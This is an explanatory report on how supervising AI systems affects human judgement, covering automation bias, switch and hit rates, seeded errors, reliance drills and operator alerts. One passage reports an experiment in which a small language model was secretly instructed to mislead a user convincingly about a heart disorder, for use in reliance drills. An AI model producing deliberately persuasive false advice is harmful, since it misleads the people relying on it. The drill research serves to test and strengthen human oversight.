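# Alerts, confirmation steps and staff rotation as safeguards for human judgement in AI-assisted work

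## How supervising an AI system changes a person's judgement

In many workplaces, including insurers, hospitals, police forces and software companies, an AI system now makes an initial decision and a person makes the final one. Regulators rely on this arrangement. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Oversight protects people only while the supervising person's judgement stays partly independent of the system. Over months of supervising, people tend to check the system less, agree with it more and lose practice at the task itself. Alerts, confirmation steps and staff rotation are meant to prevent this.

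A hypothetical claims officer at an insurance company opens about forty claims every working day, each with an AI recommendation to pay or refuse. In January she reads the file and forms a view before looking at the recommendation. By December she looks at the recommendation first and skims the file for anything odd. She is the operator, the person who reviews, approves or decides with the help of an AI system.

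Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, as when a claims reviewer refuses a valid claim because the AI recommended refusal. Under-reliance means overruling a correct recommendation. Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

An operator's switch rate is one measure of the AI's influence on her. Of the cases where she first disagreed with the AI, it is the share in which she switched to its answer. If she disagreed on 50 claims in January and switched on 10, the rate was 20%. If she switched on 30 of 50 in December, it was 60%. The rise alone doesn't show that anything went wrong, because she may have been right to switch. In one condition of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment on comparing faces, participants saw the AI's advice only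 when it contradicted their own answer. They switched in about 16% of the contradictions where the AI was wrong and about 59% of those where it was right, so their switching was selective, though far from perfect. The concern is judgement drift, which is a gradual change in an operator's decisions towards the AI's output without better evidence about the AI to justify it.

The officer's manager could test whether she is drifting by slipping twenty invented claims into her queue, each with a known mistake (a "seeded error") in the AI's recommendation. Her hit rate is the share of real or seeded errors that she detects. If she detects fifteen of the twenty, her hit rate is 75%.

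Suppose that in the second year the insurer installs an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as giving advice. The agent asks for documents and prepares payments, and the officer answers its many approval requests. As the requests accumulate, she may scrutinize them less, a decline known as approval fatigue.

### Four reasons why agreement rises

Suppose the officer agreed with the AI on 80% of claims in January and 95% in December. Her manager can see the increase on a dashboard, but it could have at least four causes.

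She may be tired. Attention can decline the longer a person checks work without a break or change, known as time on task, whether or not an AI is involved. Comparing the claims she checked at nine o'clock with those she checked at four would show this decline, and a night's sleep should mostly restore her attention.

A habit of agreeing with the AI persists after a night's sleep or a weekend off. A supervisor with this habit approves recommendations more readily, whether they are right or wrong, although she could still spot the mistakes if she checked. If she has lost skill, she would miss them even when checking. Habit and lost skill are hard to tell apart while the AI is running, and the simplest way to distinguish them is to switch it off and see how well she does alone.

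The last possibility is that the vendor improved the system in June and she noticed. Her agreement rises because the AI now makes fewer mistakes, and her hit rate on seeded errors stays the same. Her added trust is justified, and a safeguard that pushed her agreement back down to 80% would make her decisions worse.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, turn much of this into quantities that a trial can estimate. Imagine four groups of officers on the same day late in the year. One has never had the AI. Another gets it today for the first time. A third has had it every day, today included, and the fourth had it every day until yesterday and must now work without it. Call the share of correct decisions in each group Never, First, Always and Removed. Then:

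- immediate effect: δ = First − Never
- habituation effect: Δ = Always − First
- skilling effect: λ = Removed − Never
- global effect: τ = Always − Never = δ + Δ

An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose Never is 80%, First 90%, Always 84% and Removed 74%. An ordinary trial, which compares officers who always have the AI with officers who never do, would show a gain of 4 points. It would not show that the AI added 10 points on first use, that habituation then cut that gain by 6, or that the officers became 6 points worse on their own. Tiredness should largely cancel out if all four groups work the same hours. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial, but by the same reasoning an upgrade would help both newcomers and veterans, so most of its benefit should appear in δ and not in Δ.

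A negative Δ can still mean either that the operator is accepting everything or that they have grown annoyed with the system and begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews to find out which. Seeded errors would also help.

They also give a simple model of growing automation bias. The probability that an assisted operator's decision matches the AI's recommendation is

q₀ + β_Z + β_S · S

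where q₀ is how often the two would match without any assistance, β_Z is the immediate pull of seeing the recommendation, and S is a running measure of past exposure that starts at 0 and approaches 1. The weight β_S is positive. With q₀ = 0.70, β_Z = 0.10 and β_S = 0.15, agreement starts at 80% and creeps towards 95%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the AI has been right, which is what makes it a model of drift and not of learning. Wang and Baiocchi offer it as a stylised illustration and have not fitted it to real operators.

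Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance covered in one review dealt with repeated exposure. Most of the trials therefore provide little evidence about how a year of supervising an AI system affects people.

### The irony of automation

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described an "irony of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates it, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness of the situation degrade, which leaves the operator least prepared to intervene when intervention matters most.

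Automation takes over the routine cases first, and those cases gave operators their practice. Operators then spend most of their time watching the system and step in only for the cases it cannot handle, which tend to be the hard ones. For example, after an AI system has dealt with every ordinary burst-pipe claim for a year, a claims officer may have to assess a fraud unlike anything in its training data, when she has not worked through a file from the beginning in months.

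Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, claiming that oversight degrades the overseer. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can read them, so people fall back on shortcuts. They cite research on experienced developers who supervise coding agents, among other work. Those developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

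This position paper gathers evidence from many settings and argues from it. It makes a good case that the mechanism exists but is less useful for estimating its size, which surely varies between jobs. Doctors who perform colonoscopies are the best-known field case of skill loss. A fair objection to worrying about skill loss is that few people mourn the ability to do long division, and losing a skill may do little harm if the system hardly ever fails. Much depends on whether a practised person would catch the errors that remain. If so, letting supervisors fall out of practice defeats the purpose of having them.

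Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. The first is following wrong advice, as when an officer refuses a valid claim because the AI recommended refusal. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-suggested ratings. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. The second kind is missing something because the AI did not flag it. For example, an officer who opens only the invoices that a system marks as suspicious will miss a forged one it leaves unmarked.

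An operator can dispute wrong advice because it appears on the screen, but sees nothing to dispute when the system fails to flag a problem. A confirmation step on each flagged invoice gives the officer a second chance to question the flags, but it will never bring up a forged invoice that the system missed. Good results against wrong advice therefore do not show, without separate evidence, that a safeguard also works against missed problems.

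### Two experiments on inherited error

The damage described so far is to the final decision. Two sets of experiments suggest that the AI's errors also affect what people think before they see its answer, or after the AI is no longer available. In both sets, the AI gave answers that could be wrong, so the results apply to wrong advice, not to cases where the AI gives no advice.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, first showed each of fifty people 100 arrays of twelve faces, for half a second per array, and asked whether the faces in each array were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers, and the network classified 65% of new arrays as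 more sad. It amplified the participants' slight bias because their answers were noisy, and in noisy data a bias is one of the few regularities that improve prediction.

Fifty new participants then did the task, first alone for 150 trials and then with the network for 300. On each of these 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could change their own. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted, from 49.9% "more sad" when working alone to 56.3% with the network. This is an effect of d = 0.84 (Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large). The share of "more sad" answers rose gradually, from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, which is most of the way to the network's own figure.

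Another fifty people did the same with answers from human participants, and did not drift. But the human answers were also less biased than the network's, so this comparison could not separate the effect of the bias from the effect of believing the answers came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups with the labels swapped. People who saw the network's answers labelled as human drifted to 55.3% by the last block, and people who saw human answers labelled as AI reached 54.6%. Both the stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI seem to have contributed. The label had a particularly large effect on the switch rate, which fell from 33% to 17% when people believed the network's answers came from a person.

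A second task asked 120 people to estimate what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated by 25 points on average. After working with it, participants overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 beforehand (d = 0.28). This shift was modest, but it reached 5.0 points (d = 0.72) and grew with exposure in a follow-up with 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm. Working with an accurate algorithm cut participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Learning from an AI can therefore improve or worsen a person's judgement, depending on how accurate the AI is. Participants reported more influence from the accurate algorithm than from the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

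Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the drift lasts once the AI is gone. Vicente and Matute (2023) took a first step towards testing this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Their participants had the easy task of diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue by judging whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly and mislabelled all ten that had a 40/60 mix of dark and light cells. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it (d = 0.59).

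In the second experiment, AI support ended after 60 samples, and all 199 people classified 25 more alone. The error rates on the 40/60 samples in the two later experiments were as follows.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, never any AI | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, no AI then AI | 7% | 37% |

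The people who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake without it. They also carried the mistake over to new samples with a 50/50 mix, which had no correct answer. In Experiment 2, they classified 2.9 of five such samples in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 in the group that never had the AI. Perhaps most discouragingly, the participants in the bottom row of the table, half of the 197 in Experiment 3, had just classified 40 samples well on their own, but this did not protect them when the AI was introduced. Noticing errors did not protect participants either, since 81% in that experiment said they had spotted some in the AI's recommendations.

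Errors on the 40/60 samples also rose during the assisted phase. Vicente and Matute attribute this to fatigue, habituation or growing trust, but cannot say which. Fatigue seems the least likely, because the error rate of the group without the AI stayed at 5 or 6% throughout. A more serious limitation is that the unaided phase came straight after the assisted one, in the same session, although Vicente and Matute write of influence "in the long term". The experiment shows that the error persists for minutes after the advice stops, but whether it would last for days is unknown.

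Vicente and Matute have since repeated the result in a preregistered experiment with 243 people, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026). After the AI was switched off, participants who had used it without any warning got 24% of the critical samples wrong, against 6% for those who never had it. A third group, who had read a general notice that such systems can be biased and make mistakes before using the AI, got 15% wrong, which was not significantly lower than the unwarned group's rate. While the AI was on, the notice made almost no difference (32% against 35%). Warnings had looked more effective in two earlier experiments in the same paper.

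There is less independent evidence. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people who chose character traits to fit strangers' faces. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before, and recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias. This supports the finding that biased output sways people while they can see it. But the first two experiments ended with the assisted phase, so they cannot show whether the effect persists. No other team seems to have published a direct replication of either the faces task or the tissue task, or a serious challenge to them. The evidence for drift within a session is therefore fairly strong, but any claim about drift over a working year is an extrapolation from sessions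 far shorter than a single shift.

### The safeguards and how to judge them

An operator alert warns an operator or supervisor that the operator's checking seems to be weakening. A confirmation requirement blocks an action until a person approves it. It sometimes includes a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes the operator reason about the case before going on. Rotation moves people between tasks, or switches a task between assisted and unaided work, so that attention recovers and skills stay in use.

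Measuring only overall accuracy when evaluating alerts, confirmation steps or staff rotation can hide important changes in people's judgement. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, ran an online experiment with 290 people that compared an AI that recommends an answer with a "hypothesis-driven" design, which helps people weigh the possible answers themselves. Performance was identical, but the recommendations led people to require less evidence before deciding and changed which errors they made. Experts were as susceptible to these effects as novices.

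Under a better test, a safeguard preserves judgement if operators catch more of the AI's errors, do not reject more of its correct output, and keep their unaided skill. The second condition is needed because an officer who overruled every recommendation would catch every error but also reject all the correct output. The third is needed because a safeguard can improve checking in the short term while operators gradually lose the ability to check.

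Suppose the insurer introduces a confirmation step, and the claims officer's hit rate on seeded errors rises from 50% to 75%, but the share of the AI's correct recommendations she rejects also rises from 4% to 12%. She has mostly become more suspicious, even though the higher hit rate alone looks like a success. On a day when 38 of the 40 recommendations she reviews are correct, she would wrongly reject about three more of them and catch, on average, half an additional error.

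## Measuring how far the AI is steering the operator

An insurer that wants to know whether a claims officer is increasingly deferring to its AI system already has some relevant data. Its claims software can log how often she agrees with the recommendation, how long she keeps a file open and whether she opens the attachments. These records are easy to collect, but each can mislead a manager who looks at it without the others.

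### What ordinary logs can show

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the operator's final decision matches the AI's recommendation, and the override rate is the share in which it does not. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether overrides become rarer over time, or rarer as an agent's work grows more complex, because either could mean growing acquiescence. But the agreement rate depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. If it is right on 95% of claims, an officer who judges every claim perfectly will agree with it 95% of the time, only five percentage points less than an officer who accepts every recommendation unread.

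After an upgrade, operators may agree with an AI more often partly because its advice is better and partly because they check it less carefully. Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard University, describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each. Some worked without AI, while the others used a system they knew to be roughly 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. Recruiters with lower-quality AI were less inclined to automatically pick the candidate it recommended, and the 75% group outperformed the 85% group.

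Review time is more informative when a manager compares it with the difficulty of the case. Suppose the officer spent two minutes on simple claims and nine on complicated ones in January, but by December spends two minutes on both. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when review time doesn't grow with complexity, or when reviews get shorter and the approval rate stays the same. But shorter reviews aren't always worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spells out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent has made. People using it found the agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed.

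Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether operators ask for more information when the stakes rise. Counting requests or checks is a weak measure, because the checks may be the wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

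Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Colleagues formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use, much as they had in early 2024, before coding agents were common. But by June 2026 their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 level on these changes, and to 36% on changes with traceable AI use. A manager who tracked only the review rate would have missed this decline. Meanwhile, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%.

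The drop in comments per line suggests that reviewers are stretched, but cleaner or wordier code would also lower the number. Bodkin and colleagues warn that steady figures are no evidence of good understanding and that changed figures don't prove poor understanding. They would use such metrics to decide which work to examine more closely, and that seems a reasonable use of all the signals discussed so far.

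### Recording the operator's own answer first

To separate influence from coincidence, the insurer needs to know what the officer thought before she saw the recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use three measures, all restricted to cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's:

- switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements
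- over-reliance = switches when the AI is wrong ÷ initial disagreements in which the AI is wrong
- under-reliance = refusals to switch when the AI is right ÷ initial disagreements in which the AI is right

Suppose the officer's first answer differs from the AI's on 50 claims, and the AI is right on 30 of them and wrong on 20. She switches to the AI's answer on 21 of the 30 and 4 of the 20, so her switch rate is 25/50, or 50%. Her over-reliance is 4/20, or 20%, and her under-reliance is 9/30, or 30%.

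A little algebra connects the three measures. If w is the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong, then

switch rate = w × over-reliance + (1 − w) × (1 − under-reliance)

For the officer this gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.50. If the vendor improves the AI so that it is wrong in only 10 of 50 disagreements, and the officer behaves as before, her switch rate becomes 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.60. The rate rises even though she is no more likely than before to follow a wrong recommendation.

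All of these measures need the person's first answer, given before they see the AI's advice. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends refusing a valid claim and the officer refuses it. Her final decision doesn't show whether she would have refused the claim anyway or would have paid it without the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that an older convention counts both cases as over-reliance, while a newer one counts only the second. Twenty of the 22 studies had participants answer before they saw the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that the first answer also lets researchers compare the final decisions with the best that anyone could achieve by combining the person's information with the AI's.

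One difficulty with using this method in a workplace is that asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Mitchell and colleagues list this step as a safeguard in its own right, because people who have committed to a view are less likely to anchor on the AI's. If an insurer asked for first answers on a random tenth of claims, the officer's decisions on those claims might be more independent than on the rest.

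The second difficulty is that first answers can drift too, as they did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces. An operator who has absorbed the AI's bias disagrees with it less often, so she has fewer chances to switch to its answer. Her switch rate could then stay flat or fall as the AI's influence grows, so the number of initial disagreements is worth tracking as well.

Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance also requires knowing the correct answer. Experimenters know it, but an insurer may learn it only months later, when a claimant appeals. Even then, the insurer learns about wrongly refused claims but rarely about wrongly paid ones, because hardly anyone appeals against being overpaid.

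### Seeded errors at airport checkpoints

The insurer knows the correct answer for errors it has planted itself. It can also keep planting the same number of errors, at the same difficulty, as real errors become rarer. This helps it tell whether staff are correcting the AI less often because the advice has improved or because they are checking it less carefully.

Airports have used this method for years. In threat image projection, software superimposes a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb on the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It does this to a set percentage of bags, chosen at random. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button or marks the spot. The software then tells the screener that the threat was fictional, or that the screener missed one, and records the outcome and how long the image was on display.

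*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 X-ray images containing fictional threats, which 1,482 screeners at one European airport had inspected over two years, or about 430 images each. Besides allowing measurement, the fictional threats keep screeners used to finding something. Real bombs and guns almost never appear, and people become worse at finding things that are rare.

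An insurer can't copy this arrangement unchanged. The screeners in the study judged X-ray images without an AI recommendation to accept or reject, so their hit rate measured vigilance and skill but not deference. The airport's system also provided no false-alarm rates, so a screener who flagged too many bags might still have appeared excellent.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) avoided this gap by giving participants AI-written plans and drafts, some with errors and some without, and measuring rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance. The insurer could do the same by including claims where it knows the AI's recommendation is correct.

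Choosing which mistakes to plant is difficult. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test that planted 100 errors in psychology papers to see which ones AI reviewers would find. The first errors were too basic to distinguish one reviewer from another. Creating better ones required deleting necessary information as well as inserting mistakes. In a claims office, a recommendation that ignores an exclusion clause would be a better test than one with a misspelt name.

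The hit rate also depends on the kind of error planted. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked short financial briefs with one wrong figure each. They caught 89% of the figures that came from another company, but only 44–67% of the other kinds. People may find different kinds of error easy, but their hit rates call for the same caution. If the insurer plants errors that are easier to spot in December than in January, the officer's hit rate will rise even if her checking hasn't improved. The paper also cautions that planted errors can overstate how well a reviewer detects natural ones.

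### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes discreetly worsening an AI's output to test whether a person follows it. It defines over-reliance as trying to follow the AI on a problem that the person would solve better alone. By this definition, someone who misses an error they would have made themselves lacks skill but isn't over-reliant, and a drill alone can't distinguish the two cases.

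A drill has five steps:

1. Decide what mistake to introduce. It should be significant but not glaring.
2. Weigh realism against risk. An unannounced drill during real work gives the truest picture, but in a setting such as nuclear command it belongs only in a training environment.
3. Run the drill.
4. Look for harm, including faulty advice that slipped through and damage to morale, and debrief the participants.
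5. Correct any over-reliance, beginning with a warning and moving to a course if the problem continues. If many people fail, change the process or even remove the AI.

An investigator can write the mistake by hand or instruct the model to make it. Hunter and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, which heart disorder causes wide splitting of the second heart sound. The model typically gives the correct answer, atrial septal defect. When given a hidden instruction to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, it named aortic stenosis and added a plausible explanation. Such a mistake may be harder to catch than an accidental one because the model was told to make it persuasive.

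Their main example is a hypothetical clinic where an AI drafts replies to patients. As a drill, about one draft in a thousand would contain a small medical error, and the software would stop the doctor from sending it. At that rate, a doctor who answers 50 emails a day would get one drill every 20 working days and would need 400 working days to complete 20. That is far too slow to judge one doctor, but a health system with 500 such doctors would collect 25 results a day.

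Reliance drills are modelled on phishing simulations, in which companies send fake scam emails to their own staff. Hunter and colleagues sketch a trial in which at least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, a second with AI assistance, and a third with the same assistance plus one or two drills with feedback. Comparing the last two groups would show whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they lower overall performance by making people too suspicious. Nobody seems to have published a trial of reliance drills since. The drills are a reasonable way to measure how well people check the AI's answers, but it is unknown whether they improve that checking.

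### A switch rate and a hit rate together

Suppose the claims officer disagrees with the AI on 40 claims in the first quarter and 40 in the fourth. The insurer also plants 20 errors of similar difficulty in each quarter. The 95% ranges below show how uncertain her underlying rates remain with samples of this size.

| Measure | First quarter | 95% range | Fourth quarter | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
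| Switch rate | 20 of 40 (50%) | 35–65% | 30 of 40 (75%) | 60–86% |
| Seeded errors caught | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58–92% | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26–66% |

The switch rate alone shows that the officer now gives way to the AI more often, but not whether she is right to. If her over-reliance and under-reliance had stayed at the 20% and 30% of the earlier example, her switch rate could not have risen above 70%, even if the AI had been right in every disagreement. So her behaviour has probably changed, but that could be sensible if she has noticed that the AI is more reliable.

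The seeded errors show that the operator is catching fewer mistakes, but they don't show on their own that the AI is pulling her towards its answers. She might instead be tired or out of practice, or the second batch might have been harder than intended.

The operator now adopts the AI's answers more often and catches fewer of its mistakes, which is more worrying than either change alone. A better AI would explain why she adopts more answers, but would not by itself make a planted error harder to see. Judgement drift is now the leading explanation, so her manager has good reason to look at how she works.

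One more innocent explanation is that errors have become rare, so checking each claim less thoroughly may be a reasonable use of her time. Suppose the AI was wrong on 10% of claims in the first quarter and 2% in the fourth. At her two hit rates, she would have missed about 2 errors per 100 claims in the first quarter and 1.1 in the fourth. The final decisions would have improved even though she caught a smaller share of the errors.

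That defence depends on her knowing the AI's error rate. In the *Counting the Bandages* experiment, an AI reviewer was told in its instructions that 3% of the drafts had errors, when 30% did. It made no checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When it was given the true rate, no wrong figures got through. The experiment tested one model and no people, but a claims officer who overestimates the AI could plausibly check too little as well.

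Twenty seeds give only a rough measure of an officer's hit rate. The fall from 16 to 9 is 35 percentage points, but the 95% range for the true fall runs from about 5 points to 58. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would appear about 5% of the time (Fisher's exact test). If a hundred officers all had a steady hit rate of 65%, one or two would show a drop of seven or more by chance. A manager who looks only at the worst results will tend to pick out these officers. Even an officer who catches all 20 could be missing 14% of such errors, at the edge of the 95% range.

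Planting 100 errors per quarter would narrow the two ranges to about 71–87% and 36–55%, so they would no longer overlap. At forty claims a day, the planted errors would make up roughly 4% of her work. Airports usually analyse a screener's results only if the screener has seen at least 20 fictional threats in six months. Twenty is a sensible minimum for analysis, but too few to judge someone with confidence.

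### Inferring trust from behaviour

Planting errors takes effort and involves some deception. It would be convenient if software could infer an operator's trust in the AI from ordinary interactions, because trust and reliance are related. Srinivasan and Thomason had people answer 30 questions in a row with advice from a simulated AI and rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each one. Professional doctors in the study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Across three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and how often people switched their answers on the next question was between 0.80 and 0.95. These correlations use averages at each level of trust, so they overstate how well trust predicts individual decisions.

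Srinivasan and Thomason then tried five ways of estimating a person's trust without asking them. One used the AI's accuracy in the last five cases, and another compared its accuracy so far with the person's own. Two used a running score that rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. The last was a regression model trained on 45 sessions. On 900 interactions from 30 other sessions, the best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust.

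The methods were also poor at identifying moments of especially high or low trust. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A detector scores 0.5 if, for example, half its alarms are false and it misses half the real cases, so a manager who acted on its alarms would often talk to the wrong person.

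This result counts against simple records of who was right and when, but it doesn't rule out richer data. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of behaviour in chatbot use that correspond to measured over-reliance, and presents them as a first step towards detecting it in real time. However, chat logs record what a user types next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, mostly not what the user believes or later decides.

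More intrusive data may help. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) predicted trust from facial images and skin conductance, and did so better with data from six to three seconds before a decision than with data from the last three seconds. However, few claims officers would welcome being monitored by a camera and a skin sensor. Trust is also only a stand-in for whether an officer would catch a mistake, which the insurer can test directly with seeded errors.

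### Surveillance and working to the measure

An operator may object that her employer is spying on her, even without a camera, if it times her reviews, counts her overrides and plants false claims in her queue. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data in performance evaluations. They leave it to further work to determine the right trade-off. Hunter and colleagues add that staff who may be tricked at any moment could become anxious, and some might use unmonitored AI tools to evade the drills.

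One reply is to limit how the results can be used. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which staff explain AI-assisted work to independent auditors without help from an AI. Critics could similarly object that these audits make scapegoats of technical staff, so Bodkin and colleagues would hold the team responsible rather than one person, forbid retaliation and allow appeals to a review board. These protections are sensible, but so far they are only proposed, and they would do little at a company that quietly used the same results to set bonuses.

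A better reply is for the insurer to report results by team, which leaves individual officers with less to fear and loses little reliable information. Twenty seeds give little information about one officer, but 600 seeds spread across thirty officers would measure the team's hit rate to within about four points. However, in the airport data, differences between screeners were large compared with the effects of work setting, workload and time on task, so a good team average could hide a few people who miss a great deal.

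Some awareness of being monitored might even help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. If the officer knows that some claims contain seeds but not which ones, she has a reason to check every claim.

The other objection is that staff will try to improve their numbers rather than their judgement. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. An officer whose manager tracks review time can leave a file open while she makes coffee. If the manager tracks overrides, she can overrule a few low-stakes recommendations each week, and if he counts requests for information, she can send unnecessary ones.

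Seeded errors are harder to game, because the obvious way to catch them is to read the file. An officer could still reject anything unusual, so the insurer must also count the correct recommendations she rejects. Officers talk to each other, and once the same forged invoice has appeared in ten queues, the eleventh officer will probably have heard about it. The insurer therefore has to keep creating new errors.

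## Alerting operators when their checking weakens

An insurer that tracks its claims officers' hit rates can set its software to send a message when an officer's rate falls. Suppose the claims officer catches 9 of 20 seeded errors this quarter, down from 16, and the next morning the software displays a notice telling her to slow down. To build this alert, the insurer must choose the signal, threshold, recipient and wording, and decide what happens if the recipient ignores it.

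Seeded errors are the most direct signal, but at 20 per quarter, the alert may arrive months after her checking began to slip. A run of very quick approvals can be detected within the hour but is much weaker evidence. Some fast signals mean the opposite of what a manager would expect. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, pausing before typing a prompt was associated with high overreliance.

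The threshold can be fixed, such as a hit rate below 60%, or relative to the officer's own past results. A relative threshold is better at detecting drift, but it misses an officer who has checked badly since her first day.

An alert to the operator can work within seconds. A supervisor can do things the operator can't, such as shortening the operator's queue, but an alert to a supervisor looks more like surveillance. The main experiments, with quiz-takers, doctors, drone pilots and drivers, all alerted the operator, so alerting supervisors is mostly untested.

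An alert can be a general reminder to take care, a fact about the operator's recent work ("you approved your last 30 claims in under a minute each") or an instruction. If the operator ignores it, the software can do nothing further, repeat the alert, notify a supervisor or switch off the AI for the day.

### How many alerts would be right

Suppose the insurer has 100 officers, of whom 10 are drifting. Its detector catches 80% of the drifting officers, which is 8 people, and wrongly flags 15% of the other 90, which is 13.5 on average. Only 8 of the 21.5 alerts are right, or about 37%. In general,

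share of alerts that are right = d × c ÷ (d × c + (1 − d) × f)

where d is the share of officers who are drifting, c is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. The table shows how the result changes with other invented values.

| Situation, per 100 officers | Right alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 drifting, detector as above | 8 | 13.5 | 37% |
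| 2 drifting, same detector | 1.6 | 14.7 | 10% |
| 10 drifting, stricter threshold (c = 50%, f = 3%) | 5 | 2.7 | 65% |
| 10 drifting, alert only after two flags in a row | 6.4 | 2.0 | 76% |

When drift is rare, a far smaller share of the same detector's alerts are correct, because nearly all the officers it monitors are not drifting. A stricter threshold makes each alert more likely to be correct but misses half the drifting officers. Waiting for two flags in a row seems to be the best option if the detector's mistakes are independent, as the calculation assumes. However, an officer with unusual but sound habits might set it off every week, so the real gain would be smaller.

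Running the detector repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alert. If it runs weekly and its mistakes are independent, an officer who checks well has a 48% chance of at least one false alert within four weeks.

The harm done by a false alert depends on what follows it. An alert with a 37% chance of being right is poor grounds for a reprimand but a good reason to look closer. The insurer could add 20 seeded errors to each flagged officer's queue. That would take about 430 seeded errors, compared with 2,000 to test everyone, but it would still miss the two drifting officers whom the detector never flagged. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes making operators review a sample of cases at regular intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong. That could help with those two officers.

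### Interventions triggered by high trust

Srinivasan and Thomason ran the most complete test of intervening only when a person seems too trusting. Laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients from four options. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and each person made 30 decisions. Without help, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version for laypeople that overstated its confidence.

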